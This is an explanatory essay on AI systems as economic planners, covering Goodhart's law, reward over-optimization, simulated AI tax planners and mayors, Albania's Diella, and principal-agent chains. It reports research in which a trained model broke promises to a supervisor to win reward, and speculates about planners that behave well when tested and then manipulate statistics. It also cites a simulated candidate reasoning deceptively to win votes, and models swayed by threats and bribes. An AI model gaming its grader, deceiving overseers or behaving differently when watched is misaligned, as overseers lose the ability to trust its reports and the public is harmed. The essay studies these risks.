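Even if the list is short, people on it may care about those who are not. Parents look after their children's interests, and many voters support foreign aid. A planner that counted such concerns, as Manski recommends, would give outsiders some protection. How much they got would depend on how popular they were, so pandas would get more than shrimp.

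### What developers have written down

Early work on AI ethics hardly mentioned animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, reviewed 72 statements of AI principles and found that only one, from the Serbian government, discussed animals. None of the 77 university courses they checked discussed them either. They found far more mentions of the welfare of conscious machines, which were still hypothetical. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) likewise found that fairness frameworks concentrate on human categories such as race and gender, and warned that language models could entrench existing attitudes to farm animals. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals and, eventually, digital minds.

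OpenAI's published rules give its models a narrow job. The first version, in 2024, listed benefiting humanity among the assistant's objectives, which included considering potential harms to the general public, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) told models never to try to benefit humanity directly unless instructed to. Non-users still get some protection, because models must not help with serious harms and should prefer methods that cause non-users little disruption. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. OpenAI's approach is close to direct alignment, with limits on the harm models may do to others.

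Anthropic's list is longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people whose instructions the company's AI model, Claude, should follow from all those whose interests it should take into account, who include third parties and "non-human beings". Claude should weigh the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" alongside other values such as privacy, creativity and the rule of law. These values are listed in no particular order and have no numerical weights, so Claude has to judge how much an animal's welfare counts. In passages quoted by Fortune (2026) and The Decoder, Anthropic also says it does not know whether Claude itself has well-being or how much weight Claude's interests would deserve.

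Neither company wrote its document for a social planner, and a written list does not guarantee that a model will act on it. A team working with an Anima International writer tested current models and found that most call animal welfare important when asked. The models differed much more in whether they would defend it when it conflicted with something else or the user objected.

Later training can also remove a concern that earlier training instilled. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on about 3,000 invented documents that presented concern for animals as part of doing a job well. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The first model's training also included about 27 times as much relevant text, which may explain some of the gap.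 The researchers then trained both models further on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. After 5,000 of these, the first model's advantage had disappeared, so a developer could drop a group from the list of those whose welfare counts without deciding to.

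## What happens when the planner maximizes what it can measure?

Suppose a country has settled whose welfare counts and how to add it up. Its AI planner still cannot observe welfare directly, so it has to compare policies using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The proxy might be income, the employment rate, survey answers about life satisfaction, or the score from a reward model trained to predict which results people would approve of. These numbers usually rise when people's lives get better, but a planner that searches for the highest score may find a policy that raises it without making their lives better.

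The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 remark about monetary policy. He said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024). Economists now call this Goodhart's law, though most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

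In 1959 the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other regions. Ryazan delivered about 150,000 tonnes, and its party chief, Alexei Larionov, received one of the country's highest honours. The next year it delivered about 30,000 tonnes, because so many of the animals were gone. An honest count would not have prevented the disaster, because much of the first year's meat was real and the target didn't cover the herds needed to produce more.

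### Jobs and options

In *Taxation and AI* (Kasy, 2025), the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy considers algorithms that try to maximize a jobseeker's chance of finding work. He points out that forced labour would maximize employment. Economists usually measure a person's welfare by the best option open to them:

V = the highest value of u(c) among the available options c

Suppose Jana is out of work. She can take a warehouse job, which is worth 3 to her, or live on unemployment benefit while she looks for something that suits her, which is worth 5. She keeps looking. If the planner abolishes the benefit, looking is worth only 1, so she takes the warehouse job. Employment rises, but Jana's welfare falls from 5 to 3. If the planner instead subsidizes the warehouse wage until the job is worth 6, employment rises by the same amount and her welfare rises to 6. A planner told to maximize employment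 has no reason to prefer the subsidy. (A full calculation would also count what each policy costs taxpayers.)

Kasy argues that the problem gets worse as algorithms improve, because a better optimizer is more likely to sacrifice whatever nobody measures. He compares this with a theory of pay that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. If an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job, workers neglect the rest, as when teachers paid by exam results teach to the test. The theory helps explain why few employment contracts tie pay closely to measured performance. Kasy concludes that there may be many settings where we should not use powerful algorithms to maximize measurable goals.

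### When does more optimization help?

Suppose the proxy score M is a policy's true value G plus an error ξ, and that both G and ξ average zero. If they are independent and follow normal distributions, the expected true value of a policy with score m is

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

With equal variances, this is m/2. A planner that chooses a policy with a score of 4 will get only 2 on average. But a policy with a score of 6 is better on average, so the planner still gains by searching for higher scores.

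This can change if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are less rare. Let G be normal with variance 1, as before, but let the error ξ have a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + ξ²)². The error's variance is still 1.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
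| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When errors have heavy tails, a score of 10 nearly always comes from an ordinary policy with a huge error, because huge errors are much more common than excellent policies. About one policy in 5,000 would score above 10, compared with one in a trillion if errors were normally distributed. A planner that picked the top scorer from 5,000 policies would therefore do worse, on average, than one that picked it from ten.

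Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results for independent errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the tail of the errors is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, the expected true value of the top scorers eventually returns to the average for all options. If the errors have very light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the top scorers' expected true value grows without bound.

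A proxy may have to be extremely accurate to be safe under heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a case in which the true value has upper and lower limits. They estimate that if the proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. To choose safely from the top 1%, a planner would need a correlation of 0.99995.

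### Errors that depend on the goal

Measurement errors may depend on the true value. For example, the worst-run hospitals may have the most reason to inflate their figures. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore drop the assumption of independence and study two cases.

In one, the true value and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. The expected true value of policies that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

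m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If true value and the proxy's error are jointly normal with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1, an option that scores m on the proxy has an expected true value of 0.8m when their covariance is zero, 0.71m when it is 1, and m when it is −1. Optimization still helps in all three cases. Among the very top scorers, the proxy becomes less informative about which is best, but their average true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

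The other case is much worse. The true value cannot fall below 0 and averages 1, and errors tend to be larger when the true value is smaller. Policies that score above a high threshold m have an expected true value of approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b now means a thinner tail. If η is 1 and b is 3, policies that score above 10 have an expected true value of about 0.01, close to the minimum. With a thinner tail, where b is 4, it is about 0.001, so heavy tails are not the only danger. Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to show that the true value can collapse in this way, and it is not evidence of how often that happens with real proxies.

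A policy can also create measurement errors by changing the people it affects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user comes to like whatever it has shown them. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction across 100,000 versions of the system. The version that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. A planner that sets school curricula or housing policy could change people's tastes far more than a recommendation system does.

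Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should expect harmful over-optimization. They reason that nobody can write down everything people want, and that training never fully achieves even the goal developers do write down. The resulting error can grow in any direction the proxy leaves out. Since nobody can express the true goal mathematically, nobody can determine the error's shape or calculate in advance where optimization will start to do harm. They conclude that AI development needs a principled limit on optimization, and warn that without one, systems capable of resisting correction could escape human control.

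Their premises support caution more strongly than they support the prediction. As they acknowledge, the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Not knowing the shape of the error doesn't make the worst shape likely. Even if nobody can calculate the danger point in advance, people can look for it by increasing the pressure gradually and checking the results, as long as the damage is visible and reversible.

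### What happens in AI training

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model to play the part of the public. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. As n increased, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose at first and then fell, roughly following the curve

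R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model's original behaviour and its behaviour after optimization, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors cannot fully explain the fall, because with such errors the true score would have kept rising.

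Newer experiments show how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger model as the public and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log N, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. Collecting more data raises this limit only slowly. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

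Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two fairly small reward models and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the errors in those scores could still have heavy tails, and later reward models may differ.

A more recent concern is that a system may learn to pursue the score itself. A model that wants high marks and a model that wants what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy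 learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a programming task. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
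|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise nine times in ten when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done well on an honesty test it recognized as one. A planner with the same tendency might govern well in every trial and then manipulate the statistics once in office. The evidence that this tendency grows with training comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The run included no safety training, so it does not show how released models behave.

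### What the remedies cost

A planner could average several indicators. With four indicators, each with independent normal errors of the size used above, the expected true value for an average score of m is 0.8m instead of 0.5m. Averaging helps less when the indicators share an error. Income, spending and tax receipts, for example, all leave out unpaid care. One extreme error can also dominate an average. Scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 30 have an average of 7.2 but a median of 2. The median is safer here, but a planner that used it would also ignore a single extreme score that correctly indicated a disaster. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest researching how best to combine metrics.

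A planner that wanted the general welfare would treat the score as evidence about welfare, not as the goal. If it knew that the errors followed the heavy-tailed distribution in the first table, it would choose a policy with a score of 3 over one with a score of 10, without being told to stop optimizing. But it would have to know how the errors are distributed, which Maier and colleagues think is impossible.

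The planner could instead subtract a margin for uncertainty from each policy's estimated welfare. A policy estimated to yield 8 units, give or take 5, would then count as 3 and rank below one estimated to yield 5, give or take 1, which would count as 4. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of pessimism reduced over-optimization. But it favours familiar policies. In this example, the planner gives up 3 units of welfare if its estimates are right.

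Uncertainty also doesn't help with things that nobody measures. Kasy makes this point about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. The method can correct the weights on what the system measures, but it can't reveal the importance of anything left unmeasured.

Limiting optimization requires less knowledge. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if errors have heavy tails. For example, a model could behave almost exactly as before but, once in a million responses, produce one with a score of a million. That would add 1 to its average score but might not help anyone. Capping the score would prevent this.

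*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. It also finds that the right limit on the system's capabilities would both prevent the catastrophe and produce valuable results. That limit is hard to choose. A planner that never accepted scores above 3 would do well with the heavy-tailed errors in the table, but with normal errors it would get 1.5 from a policy scoring 3 instead of 5 from a policy scoring 10.

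People could also keep judging the results so that the planner can correct its proxy. This takes their time, and some effects appear too late, as in Ryazan, where the herds were already dead when deliveries collapsed. The planner's policies may also change the judges' tastes, as in the recommendation example, and a planner that aimed for a high score would have a reason to change those tastes deliberately.

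Kasy and several computer scientists have worked on algorithms that learn to maximize welfare instead of observed outcomes. They start from bandit algorithms, which try different options on a series of people and gradually favour the options that work. *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024) defines the planner's goal in the usual way, as the sum of observed outcomes.

An algorithm needs more trials to learn about welfare. Suppose 100 people take a bus when the fare is $2, and 40 take it when the fare is $4. The higher fare costs passengers between $80 and $200 in total, depending on how much the trip was worth to those who stopped travelling. If the algorithm tries a fare of $3 and finds 90 passengers, it can narrow the range to between $130 and $190. But it has to charge some people $3 to find out, even if it doesn't expect $3 to be the best fare. Algorithms also need more data to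 perform well under stricter standards of fairness, as *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) finds.

This method assumes that people choose what is good for them, so it also relies on a proxy. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay on the gap between profit and social values, makes a similar point about markets, which respond to what people will pay. Purdue Pharma marketed the painkiller OxyContin aggressively and played down the risk of addiction. McKinsey consultants proposed that Purdue pay distributors a rebate each time a customer overdosed. A planner that inferred welfare from purchases would have counted rising sales as a benefit to patients.

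## How have AI systems behaved in the planner's role?

Researchers have put AI systems in charge of simulated economies since at least 2020. The planner in these experiments usually sets taxes, because economists already have good tax formulas to compare its choices with. More recent studies use language models to simulate both the planner and the people it governs.

### A planner trained by trial and error

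In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a game in which four simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns about 22 coins per house and the least skilled about 11. Each worker's utility rises with coins and falls with effort. In each of ten tax periods, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the workers. As in Mirrlees's model, the planner can see what workers earn but not how skilled they are.

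The workers and the planner learned at the same time through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that raise its score. Training took 400 million samples of experience, and each tax period lasted only 100 steps, so the planner went through far more tax periods than any government could.

The planner's score was the total number of coins multiplied by an index of equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything. The researchers chose this score, and their method would have worked with any other. If the workers' coins from poorest to richest are x1 to x4, multiplying out the formula gives

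score = 2·x1 + (4/3)·x2 + (2/3)·x3 + 0·x4

So an extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the score. The score also leaves out effort, which the workers care about, so a planner could raise its score by driving the poorest worker to exhaustion for one more coin.

The AI planner scored 16% higher than the next-best method, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. Compared with an economy without taxes, the AI planner raised equality by 47% and reduced total income by 11%. The comparison with Saez's formula somewhat favours the AI, because Zheng and colleagues trained it on the score itself but gave the formula a different objective, which only tends to raise the score.

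The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 coins in tax. If she earns 200 in one period and nothing in the next, she pays 60. The most skilled worker learned to alternate between high and low incomes like this without being programmed to, under both the AI's schedule and Saez's. The AI planner did not stop the avoidance, but it kept its lead despite it.

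Zheng and colleagues then tested a fixed version of the AI's tax schedule on people, who played in groups of four for real money. On the original score, it did about as well as the Saez formula, so the 16% lead was gone. It beat every rival on a second measure, which adds up the players' utilities and gives more weight to those with fewer coins. The human players often blocked one another from reaching the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Some of this may have happened because the researchers had removed trading from the game after failing to find an interface that people could use. They did not recommend the schedule for any real economy.

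### Workers made from language models

Having a language model play simulated workers can make them more lifelike. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to play both the planner and 100 workers. It drew the workers' skills from US census data and gave each worker a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner read a summary of past results and adjusted seven tax brackets modelled on the US federal income tax.

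The researchers again chose the objective, a sum of utilities in which each person's weight is one divided by their income. In the seven-bracket test, they also subtracted a penalty from the utility of any worker who was dissatisfied with the taxes. The penalty could halve a worker's utility, and Llama classified which workers were dissatisfied. Measured welfare therefore depends partly on Llama's classification of which taxes would be acceptable to an entrepreneur or a teacher.

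The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over actual US rates. A schedule labeled "Saez", which the researchers tuned by trying small changes to the tax rates, raised it by 114%. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but the Saez schedule did better in both reported tests. The researchers started the tuning from the planner's solution, though. The percentages mean little, because adding a constant to everyone's utility would change them even if the outcomes stayed the same.

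In another version, the workers elected a planner each year by majority vote. With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under good policies and drifted under bad ones. In its written reasoning, one candidate proposed tax cuts that would keep its own "reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". Public choice economists expect this kind of self-interest from politicians. The same language model had worked for general welfare when instructed to, so its behaviour depended on the role it was given.

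These workers resemble Americans in their spread of incomes, but much less is known about whether they respond to taxes as Americans do. Llama's training text probably includes a good deal of economics, so its workers may behave as textbooks say people do. Their skills also never change, so the simulation leaves out the possibility that high taxes discourage people from studying.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) let the model decide more of the objective. The prompt told the planner to "build a society that you consider best for society" and gave it total freedom over the rates. But it also showed the planner two indicators, equality and productivity, and the researchers scored the results by their product. A planner that thought leisure or security mattered more would have had no figures for either and got no credit for improving them.

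The simulation had 50 households, also played by a language model, and ran for 120 months. For the first 40 months, the AI planner did no better than US tax rates or the Saez formula. After that it outperformed both, although the Saez formula controlled inflation better.

The economy with no taxes was the least productive of the four that Wang and colleagues tested, but the most productive in Zheng and colleagues' game. The teams measured productivity a little differently, Wang's by households' average wealth and Zheng's by total coins, but their results disagree on a basic point. An AI planner trained in Wang's simulation would learn that redistribution raises output, while one trained in Zheng's would learn that it lowers output. Before relying on either planner, a government would have to know which simulation was closer to its own economy.

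Newer work gives the planner a simulator. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model proposes several tax or pension policies, simulates the consequences of each and then picks one. It scored higher this way than when it chose directly, both in normal conditions and after an epidemic. The improvement in GDP was also simulated, so it depends on the same kind of assumption. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) notes that a policy may take several quarters to have an effect. A model can easily write a plausible justification for a policy long before anyone can tell whether it worked.

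### Twenty models as mayor

The results of tax experiments depend on both what a planner values and how well it predicts people's responses. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to look at values more directly. They told each of 20 language models that it was the mayor of a small town and asked it to allocate a series of tasks "fairly and efficiently" among 12 team members, one task at a time. Whoever got a task received a commission, whether or not they completed it.

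The 12 members were smaller language models that answered trivia and mathematics questions, some much better than others. The researchers grouped the questions into 63 sequences of 50, so that the same members would tend to do well throughout a sequence. A mayor who wanted the most correct answers for the least computation would therefore keep choosing the same few members, and the rest would earn nothing.

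Efficiency in the benchmark is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If six of the 12 members share all the work equally and the others get none, fairness is 0.5. The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency. Shi and colleagues also tried several simple rules in place of a model:

| Who assigns the tasks | Score | Fairness | Efficiency |
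|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 30.1 | 0.59 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 24.2 | 0.53 | 48 |
| GPT-5-High (last) | 18.0 | 0.42 | 44 |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 0.82 | 34 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 36.5 | 0.96 | 39 |
| One of those with the best returns so far | 31.2 | 0.25 | 122 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and two of the simple rules, including one in which the mayor took turns, beat all 20. The models may have been at a disadvantage, because they saw only the last three turns, while the rules used running totals.

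Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", meaning they favour total output over equality. The results were certainly unequal. GPT-5-High's fairness score is what a mayor would get by sharing all the work among five members and giving the other seven nothing. But the models were not very good at maximizing output. The most efficient one reached 69, against 122 for the rule that pursued returns. The models gave up a lot of equality for only part of the output they could have had, which looks at least partly like poor judgement.

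The label "utilitarian" is also doubtful. A utilitarian planner adds up welfare, and in this town the members' welfare comes from commissions, which they earn even when they fail. If each further commission benefits a member less than the one before, a utilitarian who cared only about the members would spread the work evenly.

Models that people preferred as chatbots tended to do worse as mayors. Shi and colleagues describe general ability, as measured by a popular chatbot leaderboard, as a poor predictor of allocation skill. But their figures suggest a negative relationship, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between the two scores across the 20 models. One reason may be that some models relied too much on the table of members' standard test results that the researchers gave each mayor. GPT-5-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck closely to this table, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave more weight to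 how members actually performed.

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) gave language models a sum of money to divide, and most models favoured equal splits, more strongly than people usually do in such experiments. The two results are compatible, because splitting a fixed sum equally doesn't reduce the total, while equality reduces output when some workers are better than others. A single test is therefore unlikely to show how a model would weigh equality in general.

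A series of comparisons can be more informative. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding which power mean best describes a model's choices. For instance, a planner that prefers Growth to Mixed among the three budgets for Eva, Finn and Gita must have a q above about 0.56. Each well-chosen question narrows the range further, so a few are enough. The language models they tested had different social preferences. A government could use this test to check a planner before appointing it, provided its answers stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

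### Lobbying the planner

The mayors' allocations did not stay the same. Shi and colleagues added a passage to the instructions of ten models to push them towards equality, using one of four kinds of persuasion. On average, this is how much the results changed:

| Persuasion | Change in fairness | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a reward for equal results | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Threat of a penalty for unequal results | +0.08 | −6.3 |
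| Evidence and appeals to accepted norms | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Argument that fairness is valuable in itself | +0.02 | −1.0 |

Some models shifted much more than average. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and reduced its efficiency by about 18. In the version published in July 2026, Shi and colleagues conclude that common persuasion strategies easily alter the models' allocations. It is a little worrying that threats and bribes worked better than reasons, especially since the models had no use for a reward.

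But this was not quite lobbying, because the persuasion was part of the instructions from whoever ran the system, which a model is supposed to follow. It also promoted equality, which the original instructions had already mentioned. Real lobbying would involve one of the 12 members asking for more work for itself, which Shi and colleagues did not test.

Two other studies come closer to the planner's role. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined how a model makes a decision after hearing from several others. They varied how many of the others tried to mislead it, how capable they were, and how long and in what style they argued, and found that these pressures can undermine the decision. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to persuade each other to hand over money.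 The models defending their money generally had the advantage, but a series of small requests worked better against them than one large one. Asking the other side for proof was a better defence than refusing outright.

Suppose a tariff would be worth $5,000 to a company and cost each of 1,000 residents $10. The residents would lose $10,000 in total, so the planner should reject the tariff. But no resident would spend an afternoon arguing over $10, while the company would pay someone to argue for the tariff. Human politicians face the same pressure. An AI planner has an additional weakness if the company can get the same model, because the company can then test thousands of arguments on its own copy and send the planner only the one that works best.

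Refusing to talk to anyone would deprive the planner of information it needs, such as a foreman's report that a machine is idle. It could instead accept only claims it can check, which fits what Sakhawat and colleagues found. Residents might also use AI assistants to write to the planner for a few cents each. That would help with the imbalance in effort, but the planner would have to work out which of the thousand letters came from real residents.

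### Albania's AI minister

The best-known case of a government giving an AI system a planner's job is in Albania. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a system named Diella as minister for public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Rama promised Diella would be immune to bribes and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Rama was arguing that a machine can supply the benevolence that officials lack.

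A week later Diella appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and told members to judge it by its function. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. According to Fortune (2025), they also boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a parliament of 140. DW noted that Rama had direct responsibility for the AI minister, so a human politician was still answerable for what it did.

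More than a year later, Diella does not appear to be awarding contracts. In the autumn of 2026 the economy minister said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a release from the government's information agency (MIA). In a speech in November, Rama said work on the new procurement system was ready to begin and Diella was "being prepared" for it. The system would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather documents. It would also help draft specifications and examine bids. MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which reproduces the speech, says people will still make the decisions.

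Rama also said in the speech that the share of contracts awarded without open competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. If that is right, Albania achieved most of the improvement through ordinary changes in law and administration, before any AI system did the job.

Sula (2026), in *Albania : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, said Diella's appointment was meant to distract from a scheme to misuse public money. In September 2026, 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relayed a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. These allegations are about people and do not show that the software favoured anyone. But bidders have little reason to trust that the minister is incorruptible if prosecutors are investigating the agency that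 built it.

### From simulations to real power

Albania has so far produced no evidence about how an AI system governs, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulations. A failure in a simulation is more informative than a success. If a model cannot divide 50 tasks among 12 members better than a simple rule, a government has good reason not to let it divide a national budget. A model that succeeds has shown only that it can manage a simulated town whose residents do not emigrate, sue, or strike.

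Even the failures are going out of date, because the newest models in Shi and colleagues' benchmark are from September 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. A current model might notice that taking turns gives a high score and do that, but its score would then be weak evidence of what it values.

None of these experiments put a human official in the planner's role. Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with formulas and with US tax rates, which Congress wrote for a different economy, and Shi and colleagues compared theirs with simple rules. Public choice economists would want to know whether an AI mayor does better than a human mayor who has the same information and faces the same lobbyists. An AI mayor that does worse than random choice might still do better than a human mayor who favors a relative.

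A government could test an AI system in this role by choosing districts at random and letting the AI allocate a small budget in some and officials in the others. The government would learn how real people respond, and could reverse the decisions if they turned out badly. But if the AI had learned to pursue high scores, as the late version of o3 seems to have done, it might stop behaving well after the trial.

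## If the AI serves its principal, who is the principal?

Even if Diella, Albania's AI minister, ever awards contracts and follows its instructions perfectly, Albanians will still depend on the people who write those instructions. The prime minister who appointed Diella and the agency that built it are supposed to act for the public, but they may want something else. That would create agency loss, the gap between what a principal wants and what the agent does.

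LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, summarizes how economists explain this gap. The agent may do things the principal cannot see, or may have faults she could not detect before the appointment. Even a principal who sees what went wrong may be unable to prove it in court. If she could see and prove everything, she could avoid a loss from differing goals by writing a contract that paid only for what she wanted. An agent who shares the principal's goals can still cause a loss by making mistakes she cannot spot.

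### From citizens to sub-agents

Suppose a country gives an AI planner the job of regulating factories like the one on the river. Between the citizens and the factory there is now a long series of principals and agents:

| Principal | Agent | What the principal can see | How the principal can reward or dismiss the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Legislators | Speeches and votes, if they follow them | One vote every few years, on all issues at once |
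| Legislators | Regulators | Reports and testimony, mostly prepared by the regulators | Budgets, new laws and, in some countries, dismissal |
| Regulators | AI company | What the company must disclose and what inspectors find | Contracts, licences and fines |
| Company's owners | Managers | Accounts and the share price | Pay, and dismissal through the board |
| Managers | Engineers | Code and test results | Pay, promotion and dismissal |
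| Engineers | AI model | Its behaviour in tests and some of its internal workings | Training, replacement or shutdown |
| AI model | Sub-agents, which are AI agents that do parts of its job | Everything they write, if it reads it | New instructions, or ending their work |

Control is much tighter at the bottom of the table than at the top. An engineer can run the same test on a model a thousand times and change the model the next day, while a voter gets one vote every few years. But the engineer can't observe the model's goals directly, and test results can mislead, as they could have with the late version of o3.

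The company's managers have two principals, who may disagree. Regulators can fine the company, but its owners appoint and pay the managers. LaCroix uses "shareholders" for everyone who builds, sells, uses or regulates an AI system, and "stakeholders" for everyone it affects. The most serious misalignment arises when the shareholders and stakeholders are different people. The table includes the factory's neighbours only as voters, so it omits any who live across the border.

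Agents also influence their principals. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with the US Congress, helping to write the rules that its regulators would apply to it. The draft leaked, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, complained that the bill would also make it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. He also listed steps it had taken for safety even though they hurt the company, such as supporting a state AI law when regulation was unpopular.

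### What a perfect last link would fix

In the factory example, society does best at 4 tonnes a day, and an output d tonnes away from 4 costs society d² dollars a day. Suppose each link in the chain after the citizens adds half a tonne. The legislators want the owner's donations, and the ministry relies on the owner's figures. The company that supplies the planner also sells software to factories, so it sets the planner to favour production. The model then misinterprets its instructions.

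| Who decides | Output they would choose | Daily loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 4 tonnes | $0 |
| Legislators | 4.5 tonnes | $0.25 |
| Ministry | 5 tonnes | $1.00 |
| Company | 5.5 tonnes | $2.25 |
| Model | 6 tonnes | $4.00 |

The result is 6 tonnes, the same amount the owner would have chosen without a planner. If engineers fixed the model to do exactly what the company wanted, output would fall to 5.5 tonnes. That would save $1.75 a day, but society would still lose $2.25.

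Perfect obedience at the last link can even make things worse. Suppose the model replaced a human inspector who lived by the river and quietly held the factory to 5 tonnes, although her instructions allowed 5.5. Her employer would count this as agency loss, but it saved society $1.25 a day. A perfectly obedient model would allow the full 5.5 tonnes and end the saving.

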